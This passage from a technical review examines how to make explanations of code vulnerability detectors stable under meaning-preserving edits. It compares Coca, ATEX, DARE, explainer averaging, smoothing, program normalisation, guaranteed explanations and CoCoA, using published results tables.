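| Coca | ReVeal | 34.36 | 44.97 |
| Coca | Devign | 30.89 | 39.64 |
| Coca | DeepWukong | 25.83 | 34.22 |
| P2IM | ReVeal | 28.94 | 36.29 |
| P2IM | Devign | 22.56 | 29.27 |
| P2IM | DeepWukong | 23.11 | 28.10 |
| IVDetect | its own | 17.06 | 25.19 |

The older explainers improved when only the classifier's training changed, which is the best evidence that training the classifier helps. Contrastive training of ReVeal added 7.4 points to P2IM's score. Replacing P2IM with Coca's explainer added 5.4 points without contrastive training and 8.7 with it, so the two parts of the method matter about equally.

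The tests on ReVeal after contrastive training also support combining sufficiency with necessity. GNNExplainer found 47% of the relevant statements, but only 23% of the statements it marked were relevant. For CF-GNNExplainer, the figures were 35% and 39%, and for Coca they were 58% and 50%.

One example is an OpenSSL function that squares large numbers and can write past the end of a buffer. D2A lists lines 7, 9 and 13 as relevant. Coca marked lines 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13, an overlap of 3/5. P2IM marked seven lines but missed line 9, an overlap of 2/8.

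D2A is an unreliable standard, however. Its labels come from the warnings of a static analyser, a tool that looks for flaws without running the code. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked a sample of its vulnerable functions by hand and found that only 28.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 54.3% for Big-Vul and 80% for Devign. Cao and colleagues had two security experts confirm labels, which should have removed some of the errors. The remaining errors affect every row of the table, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Without a baseline of random marks, it is also unclear how much of the overlap would occur by chance.

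### Five people and fifty functions

Cao and colleagues also asked three master's students and two security experts to rate Coca's explanations of 50 vulnerable functions, ten per person. In 86% of cases, the participants agreed at least somewhat that the explanation contained enough information to understand the flaw, and in 94% they agreed at least somewhat that it was concise enough.

These ratings are hard to interpret, because the participants saw D2A's description of each flaw and its list of relevant statements next to the explanation. They only had to judge whether the marks fitted a known answer, which is easier than using the marks to find a flaw. Nobody rated a rival explainer, and only one person rated each function. The study used DeepWukong, which the paper calls the best-performing detector, although ReVeal ranks first in its results. With DeepWukong, the explanations covered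 only 48% of the relevant statements on average, so either many of those statements are unnecessary for understanding a flaw or the participants rated generously.

### The test that Coca leaves out

All of Coca's explanation scores measure localisation accuracy. Cao and colleagues do not compare the explanation of a function with that of its edited copy, and they leave measures of consistency and stability to future work. They also do not test the detectors on edited functions, so they base their claim that training made the detectors more robust on better F1 scores for ordinary code.

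Better localisation makes robustness more plausible, since a detector that relies on the overflow itself should be less sensitive to renaming the buffer. But contrastive training makes the vectors for two complete programs similar. It does not directly align their gradients or the scores of their fragments, so explainers that depend on either could still mark different lines.

The experiment would take little work. A tester could take ReVeal with and without contrastive training, edit functions that both versions flag correctly, and compare how much GNNExplainer's marks before and after each edit overlap for the two versions. Some edits should be ones the training did not use. Inserting a dead branch would be a good choice, because it is not among Coca's six edits and it lowered ReVeal's recall by 21 points in tests by Das and colleagues.

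### Training for stable explanations directly

Image researchers have trained classifiers to resist manipulated explanations. The obvious way is to add a penalty whenever the gradient at a training image differs from the gradient at a slightly altered one. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, point out that training on gradients requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and that the penalty treats the current explanation as correct even if it is noisy.

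Their method, ATEX, constrains only the predictions. If the output does not change when the input moves at right angles to an explanation φ, the gradient must point along φ. ATEX fine-tunes a copy g of the original model f as follows:

1. Calculate the explanation φ of an image x, averaging gradients over noisy copies to remove noise.
2. Move x a random distance forwards or backwards along φ to get a point xⁱ.
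3. Move xⁱ a random distance at right angles to φ to get a point xᵖ.
4. Train g to give xᵖ the output that f gives xⁱ.

The loss for one image is

J = L(g(x), f(x)) + α Σ L(g(xᵖ), f(xⁱ))

where the first term keeps g close to f on real images. The step along φ lets the output keep changing in that direction, so that g does not simply become flat.

The function max(x₁, x₂), whose gradient jumps where the two features are equal, shows how ATEX changes a model. At (1, 1), the averaged gradient is about (½, ½), so a step at right angles to it leads to a point such as (1.1, 0.9). The original model outputs 1.1 there, but ATEX trains the copy to output 1.0. The copy comes to resemble the average of the two features, whose gradient is (½, ½) everywhere, so its explanation is stable because it computes a different function. That may be acceptable if the detector's sharp corners were accidents of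 training, but less so if "the stronger of two warning signs" was the right rule.

Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Their baseline networks already used softplus, the smooth replacement for ReLU. Under the strongest untargeted attack on the clothing pictures, the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed the same was 0.70 with ATEX and 0.48 without. On the digits, it was 0.81 with ATEX and 0.68 without. ATEX scored better in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its advantage grew with the strength of the attack. Accuracy on the clothing pictures fell from 88.4% to 87.0% as the training covered larger changes.

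### From pixels to tokens

ATEX can't be applied directly to code, because a step along φ or at right angles to it almost never produces a real program. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) describes the same difficulty for adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs chosen to make it fail. Searching through actual program edits is hard to optimise, so the paper's method alters the tokens' vectors instead, which produces only "virtual" examples. ATEX could also alter these vectors, but it would then stabilise explanations in a small region around each token's vector, and a new variable name usually lies far outside that region.

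Working with real edits is possible but difficult. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) trained models against an adversary that chains several meaning-preserving edits, and found that training on single edits also gave robustness to longer chains. For ATEX, renamed copies could serve as xᵖ, since renaming should not change the output. Finding real programs for xⁱ is harder, because they have to differ from the original in exactly the features that matter to the prediction. Pairs of flawed and repaired functions might work.

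The closest working example comes from medical text. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, adapted a method for images that trains on the explanations themselves. They replaced its gradient steps with word substitutions. A language model proposes words that fit the context, and the attack keeps the ones that change the explanation most. Training then minimises

(1 − δ) · prediction loss + δ · distance between the explanations before and after

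They compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which only tries to keep the label correct. The table shows the cosine similarity between Integrated Gradients explanations before and after an attack, where 1 means that they point in the same direction:

| Texts | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on labels | Training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research abstracts | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
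| Patients' drug reviews | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | no result |

Making the labels robust helped a lot on the abstracts but hardly at all on the reviews, so a robust classifier does not guarantee robust explanations. Training on the explanations worked on both, including with explainers not used in training. There is no result for the discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words. Ivankay and colleagues warn that the method needs a lot of GPU memory because it has to store the calculation of every explanation. Long functions could also need too much memory.

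### Do defences against label attacks make explanations worse?

There is a mathematical reason to expect robust labels and robust explanations to occur together. Tang and colleagues show that the simplest gradient attack on a label moves the input in the direction of the gradient explanation, up to sign and scale. If the explanation varies widely between inputs, an attacker has many directions to try, and a defence has to block all of them.

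Others expect robustness and explanation quality to conflict. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes image classifiers' features easier for people to interpret. But in other kinds of data, robust features need not match patterns people recognise, and the same training can lower the fidelity of explanations.

Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, tested whether making a classifier robust improves its explanations, using graphs of citations and purchases instead of code. They applied seven defences to six GNNs and explained the predictions with GNNExplainer. They conclude that most defences improve interpretability but that adversarial training is bad for stability. Their results do not support the claim about adversarial training. They measure stability as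 the distance between explanations before and after a small random change to the graph, so lower is better, and adversarial training reduced this distance by more than two thirds in every group of tests.

Much of that improvement may be an illusion, however, because the defended networks also had far smaller explanations. If explanations shrink but keep the same proportion of features in common, the distance between them falls with the square root of their size. The table compares the distance that this effect alone would produce with the distance that Lukyanov and colleagues measured after adversarial training:

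| Graphs | GNN layers | Share of features marked, undefended | Share marked, defended | Distance, undefended | Distance expected from size alone | Distance, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 2 | 0.347 | 0.010 | 1.504 | 0.255 | 0.257 |
| Citations | 3 | 0.350 | 0.007 | 1.607 | 0.227 | 0.229 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.798 | 0.355 | 2.227 | 1.485 | 0.622 |
| Purchases | 3 | 0.574 | 0.241 | 2.436 | 1.578 | 0.713 |

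The smaller size accounts for the whole improvement on the citation graphs, but the explanations seem to have become more stable on the purchase graphs.

The only clear sign of harm is a drop in fidelity for three-layer networks on purchase graphs, from 0.925 to about 0.85 with every defence. Fidelity rose in the other three groups, and the drop is smaller than the spread of the individual results. The meaning of the number is also uncertain, since the paper treats higher fidelity as better but prints a formula for which lower would be better. This benchmark is therefore weak evidence against training the classifier first, and not much stronger evidence for it.

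### How robust code models have become

Contrastive training is now common in vulnerability detection. Kaniewski and colleagues list six studies that use it. They also list a more direct approach, which edits programs to find out which spurious features, such as variable names, a detector depends on, and then removes their influence with methods from causal inference. *PatchCon* (November 2026) bases its contrastive training on patches. Comparing a flawed function with its repaired version encourages the detector to rely on the flaw, whereas Coca's supervised loss compares vulnerable functions with mostly unrelated safe ones, which the detector can tell apart by other cues. *PatchCon* classes ReVeal as an early contrastive method, and that existing training may be why ReVeal had the smallest F1 gain from Coca relative to its starting score.

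Robustness has improved only slightly. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four meaning-preserving edits and found that most models then detected fewer flaws or raised more false alarms. One model held up better, and the paper suggests contrastive pretraining as the reason.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, measured how much of the damage such training can repair. They continued the pretraining of four small code models on Java and Python functions and their edited copies. Their loss resembles Coca's supervised one, but it groups all versions of the same function instead of all functions with the same label. They then trained the models to recognise which exercise a program solves, and tested them on programs with every applicable edit at once. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

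| Model | Test programs | Unedited | Edited | Edited, after the new pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | C and C++, 104 exercises | 98.51 | 50.97 | 53.67 |
| CodeBERT | C++, 1,400 exercises | 89.63 | 39.92 | 43.69 |
| CodeBERT | Python, 800 exercises | 98.92 | 63.26 | 82.42 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Python, 800 exercises | 99.06 | 78.52 | 84.60 |

The pretraining helped in every comparison, even for C++, which it did not include. But in the median case it recovered only 8.7% of the accuracy lost to the edits. On a second task, finding programs that do the same thing, it recovered 29.6%. He and colleagues used the same six kinds of edit for training and testing, so unfamiliar edits could do more damage. They did not examine explanations. CodeBERT was still wrong on nearly half of the edited C and C++ programs, so a test of explanation robustness would have to leave out many of them because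 the edits would have changed their predicted labels.

*Fool Me If You Can* (2026) made 9,565 edited versions of 620 compiled programs and used SHAP and saliency maps to show that the edits changed which tokens mattered to models that compare such programs. But its aim was to explain why the models' decisions failed, not to compare explanations when the decision stayed the same.

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) came closest to the missing measurement in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*. They had GPT-4 edit programs in 28 ways and kept 35,498 versions that still passed the tests on the programming site LeetCode. The edits misled CodeBERT about the author in 17.8% of cases and its contrastively trained counterpart in 15.7%. For GraphCodeBERT, the figures were 17.9% and 16.6%. An attack that searches for the most damaging variable names succeeded in 67%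 to 80% of cases against five models, including both contrastive ones, so contrastive training gives little protection against a determined attacker.

Dipongkor and colleagues also explained the models' predictions with Integrated Gradients. Among different programs by the same author, the top 30% of features overlapped by 84% to 94%. They do not report the overlap between a program and its edited copy, although they had the edited programs, the explainer, and models with and without contrastive training.

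## Averaging, smoothing and higher-level explanations

Robin and Coca both depend on training. Other defences change the classifier little or not at all, and instead alter how its explanation is calculated or presented. Most of them come from work on images and text. Li and colleagues state that no such method can be adapted to code, because code must follow strict grammar rules and an altered vector may not correspond to any real program. This is a serious obstacle for some of the methods but doesn't affect others.

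### Averaging several explainers

In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) proposed combining several explainers. Their method scales each explainer's scores to add up to 1, then averages each feature's scores across the explainers.

They prove that the average is at least as accurate as a typical explainer. Let E* be a hypothetical true explanation, Eⱼ the explanation from explainer j, and Ē the average. Then

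average of ‖Eⱼ − E*‖² = ‖Ē − E*‖² + average of ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

The last term measures how much the explainers disagree. It is never negative, so the averaged explanation's error cannot exceed the explainers' average error. Suppose two explainers score two lines of code as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first is right. Their squared errors are 0 and 2, which average 1. The averaged explanation (½, ½) has a squared error of 0.5, which is lower than that average but higher than the first explainer's error.

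Averaging can also dilute an attack. When Rieger and Hansen altered photographs to fool guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients, the explanations from LRP changed much less. If an attack moves all of one explainer's scores to a harmless feature and leaves two other explainers unchanged, two thirds of the average still comes from the original scores. An attacker who knows about the averaging has to find one change that alters all three explanations.

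Rieger and Hansen tested this harder case by giving the attacker the network's weights and the exact mixture of explainers. The attacker altered 100 photographs so that the explanation of each would resemble that of a different photograph. The table shows how much closer the explanations came to that target, so lower is better:

| Explainer | Rise in correlation | Rise in overlap of the top 10% |
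|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Averaging helped, but correlation still rose by 0.54, which is a large change. On a third measure, squared distance, the average did only slightly better than plain gradients (0.89 against 0.92). Averaging also gives no protection against an attacker who can change the network's weights, since such attacks carry over to all the explainers considered, as Rieger and Hansen note.

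The objection about grammar does not apply to averaging, which creates no altered inputs of its own. Li and colleagues cite a later version of this work, Rieger and Hansen's *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020). The method is not specific to images.

Hu and colleagues found that explainers agree little on code, which is the main difficulty with averaging them. Suppose three explainers each give a score of 0.6 to a different line and 0.1 to the two lines the others score highest. All three lines then average 0.27, and a tiny change in the scores after a renaming decides which one comes first. Poor explainers can also outweigh good ones. For example, averaging the seven explainers that mostly marked root nodes on ReVeal would give a stable explanation of little use to a reviewer.

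Attacks may also transfer better between explainers for code graphs than between explainers for images. GXAttack, which targeted PGExplainer, also worked against GNNExplainer and GNN-LRP. Nobody seems to have tested averaging on code. Combining LIME, LEMNA and Zou and colleagues' method would take about four minutes per program on DL-CAIS, whereas combining gradient methods would take little compute.

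### Smoothing with noise

Instead of averaging several explainers, SmoothGrad averages one explainer over many slightly altered inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three steps: add random noise to the input, calculate the gradient at each noisy copy, and average the gradients. For n copies, the explanation is

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

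Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input softens the jump in the gradient of max(x₁, x₂). At (1.00, 0.99), the first feature gets all the attribution in each noisy copy where it is still larger. With σ = 0.1, the difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the first feature stays larger with probability Φ(0.01/0.14), or about 0.53, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The smoothed attribution is therefore (0.53, 0.47). Moving to (0.99, 1.00) changes it to (0.47, 0.53), whereas the plain gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

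A reviewer who sees only the top feature would still see it change. Random sampling could also easily make two runs on the same input rank the features differently. With 50 noisy copies, each score has a standard error of about 0.07, while the first feature's score is only 0.03 above one half. Getting the order right 98% of the time would take about 1,250 copies.

The result also depends on the amount of noise. With σ = 0.01, the attribution still swings from (0.76, 0.24) to (0.24, 0.76). With σ = 1, it barely moves, but it also becomes less informative. At (1.0, 0.5), where the first feature is clearly larger, that feature receives almost all of the attribution with σ = 0.1 but only 0.64 with σ = 1.

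Tests on images show both the benefit and the risk of smoothing. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) found SmoothGrad more robust than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, both in theory and experiments. It also tested a variant with uniform noise, and neither version was best on every measure. *SAM* (2020) found that, with more smoothing, one network's explanation came to resemble another network's explanation of a different prediction. A stable explanation produced this way may reveal little about the network it is supposed to explain.

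### What replaces noise for code

There is no token halfway between `buf` and `data`, but the classifier converts tokens into vectors, and SmoothGrad can add noise to those. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) points out that an altered vector may not match any word, which prevents attackers from simply reusing image attacks on text. An attacker has to submit a real text or program, but a defender can use the noisy vector directly because the network has a gradient there even if no program corresponds to it.

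Li and colleagues' objection is therefore too strong when applied to smoothing. Robin's own mixup stage trains on vectors that may not match any real program.

Noisy vectors are also out-of-distribution inputs, so the classifier's gradients there may mean little. In addition, a new variable name's vector can be far from the old one's, and noise strong enough to cover that distance would distort the other tokens too. Researchers have applied SmoothGrad to vulnerability detectors, but its effect on explanations of programs with renamed variables is unknown.

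Averaging over real edited copies avoids both drawbacks. For renaming, it could work as follows:

1. Make copies of the program, drawing every variable's name at random from a fixed pool.
2. Discard the copies that the classifier labels differently.
3. Run the explainer on each remaining copy.
4. Match the lines of the copies and average their scores.

The first step ignores the original names, so a program and its renamed version draw from the same set of copies, and their averaged explanations differ only by chance. If a line's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across renamings, averaging its scores over 25 copies reduces the standard error to 0.02. For DL-CAIS, 25 runs would take about 26 minutes with LIME and about 0.04 seconds with Robin's trained explainer.

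This argument fails for edits that the procedure can make but not undo. If a program already contains a dead branch, all its copies will contain it too, unless the procedure can also remove dead code.

Averaging can also hide a fault in the classifier. The hypothetical detector adds 0.5 to a program's score for a variable called `buf` and 0.4 for an unlimited read. If `buf` is one of 20 names in the pool, the name contributes only 0.025 on average, so the explanation ranks the unlimited read first for both versions of the program. This helps someone looking for the program's flaw but misleads someone checking what the detector relies on. Nobody seems to have published a test of this procedure on a code classifier.

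### Rewriting programs into a standard form

Another option is to convert every program into a standard form before classifying it, for example by renaming its variables `var0`, `var1` and so on. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) give the theory in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. They group all programs that a chosen set of edits can turn into one another, and pick one member of each group as its standard form. If the classifier reads only standard forms, no sequence of those edits can change its output.

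The same reasoning applies to explanations, although Wang and colleagues did not test them. Any edit that the standard form undoes would leave the explanation unchanged, just as renaming does with VulDeePecker's placeholders, provided that the explainer uses no random sampling and a tool traces its marks back to the original lines.

Finding an exact standard form can mean listing a huge number of equivalent programs. Wang and colleagues instead built FastNorm, which applies one-way rewrites until no more apply. For example, it turns `for` loops into `while` loops and replaces C input and output calls with C++ ones. Each rewrite reduces a count, such as the number of `for` loops, so the process always ends.

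They tested it against a search-based attack on authorship classifiers, using the same 1,632 files as Li and colleagues. The attack has 42 kinds of edit, of which FastNorm covers 35. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the recurrent design that DL-CAIS uses:

| Test programs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.4 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Attacked with the 35 covered edits | 21.1 | 30.8 | 73.7 |
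| Attacked with all 42 edits | 0.9 | 25.1 | 71.5 |
| Attacked with the other 7 edits | 21.1 | 26.2 | 49.9 |

The defence worked far better than adversarial training, which had to use a weakened attack to finish in reasonable time and still took more than 20 days. Converting the programs to the standard form took less than 12 hours. The strongest attack on this defence used only the seven edits that FastNorm cannot undo.

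If FastNorm always converted equivalent programs to the same form, the 35 covered edits would have had no effect. The drop from 78.7% to 73.7% shows that it sometimes leaves them in different forms, so their explanations could still differ. FastNorm also leaves variable and function names unchanged because Wang and colleagues considered them too important for identifying authors, but renaming is the edit with the most evidence of harm to explanations.

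Standard names are easy to add, but the order of statements needs a standard form too. If a tool numbers variables in order of appearance, swapping two independent declarations also swaps their names. The rewriting tool can also contain errors. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, removed comments, type hints and local names from Python programs written by language models. One early version of their tool missed some names, and another broke imports inside functions. The final version did not reduce the share of programs that passed their tests. A trained classifier could still tell most pairs of authors apart after the rewriting, so a standard form leaves plenty of style for a classifier to rely on.

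### What a standard form discards

The 10-point drop in accuracy on unedited programs is partly unavoidable, because DL-CAIS identifies authors by the habits that FastNorm removes. A vulnerability detector should lose less accuracy, since renaming a buffer doesn't affect whether it overflows. *RealVul* (2024), a detector for web applications, replaces variable names for this reason but keeps function names, which help show what a function does.

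Even so, names seem to help detectors. When *Game Rewards Vulnerabilities* (2024) replaced variable and function names with symbols, F1 fell by 13.03% for CodeBERT and 7.95% for CodeT5. Some of this benefit may be specific to a project. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026), renaming identifiers in the test code worsened detectors' ranking of vulnerable functions when the training and test functions came from a random split, but improved it slightly when they came from different projects.

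Removing more than names can also remove the flaw from the code. *Variables are a Curse in Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Groppe et al., 2024) removes the values of constants and replaces array sizes, so that `char[8]` and `char[1024]` both become `char[N]`. The standard repair in the SARD example enlarges the 50-character buffer. If the program declares its buffers as arrays, the flawed and repaired versions end up with identical declarations. Groppe et al. suggest a finer scheme that groups array sizes by range, but sizes of 50 and 100 would both fall into its range from 0 to 256.

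Converting code to a standard form also requires retraining the classifier. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* disturbed existing detectors by replacing names such as `delta` with names such as `VAR2`. Standardising the names in an unchanged classifier's input would amount to the same edit.

### Explanations with a guarantee

Averaging and smoothing make a changed explanation less likely but prove nothing about a particular program. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, calculate explanations of text classifiers that come with a proof. They look for the smallest set of words E such that

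M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that keeps the words in E and changes the others within set limits

In most of the tests, each word outside E can take any vector in a box that encloses the vectors of its k nearest words. A verification program either proves that the classifier M keeps the same label throughout these boxes or returns a counterexample, which the search uses to choose the next candidate set.

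The proof covers the label but does not ensure that the same words stay marked after an edit. For the hypothetical detector, either the name `buf` or the unlimited read is enough to guarantee the label, so both are smallest explanations of the original program and the search may return either. After someone renames `buf` to `data`, only the unlimited read still guarantees the label.

La Malfa and colleagues also let the user exclude words from the explanation. For code, a user could exclude all variable names, and the search would then return the unlimited read for both versions. If no valid explanation exists without the names, some permitted change to them alters the label, at least within the boxes. La Malfa and colleagues used this test on film reviews and found predictions that depended on people's names. The test would be useful for code classifiers because it reveals a dependence on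 names that averaging would hide.

The objection about grammar is also weak here, because a proof for everything in a box covers the real words in it, even though the box also contains many vectors that match no word. Li and colleagues group this work with methods that use adversarial training, although it explains a finished network and does not retrain it. A more important limitation is that the method assumes a fixed number of words, so it could cover renaming but not inserted statements or rewritten loops.

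The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters, while CodeBERT, which is small by current standards, has more than 100 million. The texts had at most 100 words, and each word's vector had only five numbers. Under a simpler limit that let each vector move by up to ε, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the faster algorithm's reported running time from 8 to 2,540 seconds. At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for one ten-word review was the entire review.

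The proofs can catch failures that sampling misses. Anchors, the rule-based explainer that Fan and colleagues tested on malware, uses random samples to estimate how often the label stays the same. On one set of film reviews, its rules for a fully connected network had an average estimated reliability of 99.6%, but only 12.5% of them passed the verification test.

### From tokens to concepts

Even a stable attribution may be hard to interpret. If an explainer marks `<`, the classifier might be treating it as a comparison, part of a type, or the start of a PHP block. CoCoA, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tries to resolve this ambiguity by linking marked tokens to 350 clusters of the model's internal vectors. It runs Integrated Gradients and takes the top tokens that together account for half of the total attribution. A small classifier then assigns each token to a cluster,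 and a language model describes what the cluster's members have in common.

Sharma and colleagues regard the clusters as more robust than token attributions. To measure this, they cluster the vectors again after editing the code, match the old and new clusters one to one, and subtract the average Jaccard overlap from 1. The result is their sensitivity index, where 0 means that the clusters are identical. The edits include:

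| Edit | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Replace identifiers with canonical ones | 0.000 |
| Negate Boolean expressions | 0.232 |
| Turn `switch` statements into `if` statements | 0.301 |
| Rename identifiers | 0.325 |
| Insert statements that do nothing | 0.416 |
| Reorder statements | 0.469 |

The published average of 0.288 covers 14 results, but only 11 come from edits. The other three compare versions of the model fine-tuned for different tasks, and two of those have an index of exactly zero. The average for the 11 edits is 0.312, which corresponds to an average Jaccard overlap of 0.69. Sharma and colleagues do not report how much the clusters differ when they repeat the clustering on unedited code, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the edits.

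They also state that token attributions often fluctuate under such edits, but did not measure this. Other studies make this plausible for some explainers, though not specifically for Integrated Gradients on these models. CoCoA's explanations also start from token attributions. An edit that moves the attribution from `<` to `>` may leave the cluster unchanged, but one that moves it to `printf` will probably change the concept too.

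A fair test would compare the sets of clusters that CoCoA reports before and after an edit and correct for chance, because larger units overlap more even when chosen at random. Two random sets of 10 tokens from 200 have an expected Dice overlap of 0.05. If those 200 tokens are grouped into 40 clusters, two random sets of 10 clusters have an expected overlap of 0.25.

The evidence that concepts help people comes from a small study on recognising programming languages. Three researchers judged whether the top token explained each prediction, and whether information about its cluster helped. The token was enough in 24.3% of cases. The cluster helped in another 37.0%, which is the reported gain of 37 percentage points. Neither was enough in the remaining 38.7%.

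The participants also saw an opinion on whether the cluster helped to identify the language, written by a language model whose prompt included the correct language. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuasive text rather than from the cluster. The study did not involve vulnerabilities or edited programs. Sharma and colleagues also report that unstable attributions caused difficulties on their other task, detecting compilation errors.

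### Choosing between the five

The methods differ most in the access they need and in what researchers have tested on code:

| Defence | Access needed | Main cost | Evidence on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging explainers | whatever each explainer needs | one run per explainer | no known test |
| Smoothing with noisy vectors | gradients | one gradient per noisy copy | runs on code, but no known test with edits |
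| Smoothing with edited copies | ability to run an explainer | one run per copy | no known test |
| Standard form | training data and the right to retrain | converting every program, and often some accuracy | strong for labels, none for explanations |
| Guaranteed explanations | all weights of a very small network | up to hours per input | no known test |
| Concepts (CoCoA) | gradients and internal vectors | 6 hours of clustering for CodeBERT, 44 for DeepSeek-Coder | stability of clusters, and a study with three people |

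A standard form is the most promising of the five for a classifier that its owner can retrain. It gives an exact guarantee for the edits it fully covers and, unlike the other four, prevents the retrained classifier from relying on the details it removes. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about images: an explanation method that accounts for harmless changes can become more consistent while the classifier still relies on unstable evidence.

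Someone who can only query a classifier has fewer options, but averaging explanations over renamed copies of the code would still work with any explainer that needs only the classifier's outputs. The average should come with a count of how many copies received a different label. If many did, the classifier depends on the names, and a stable average would hide this.
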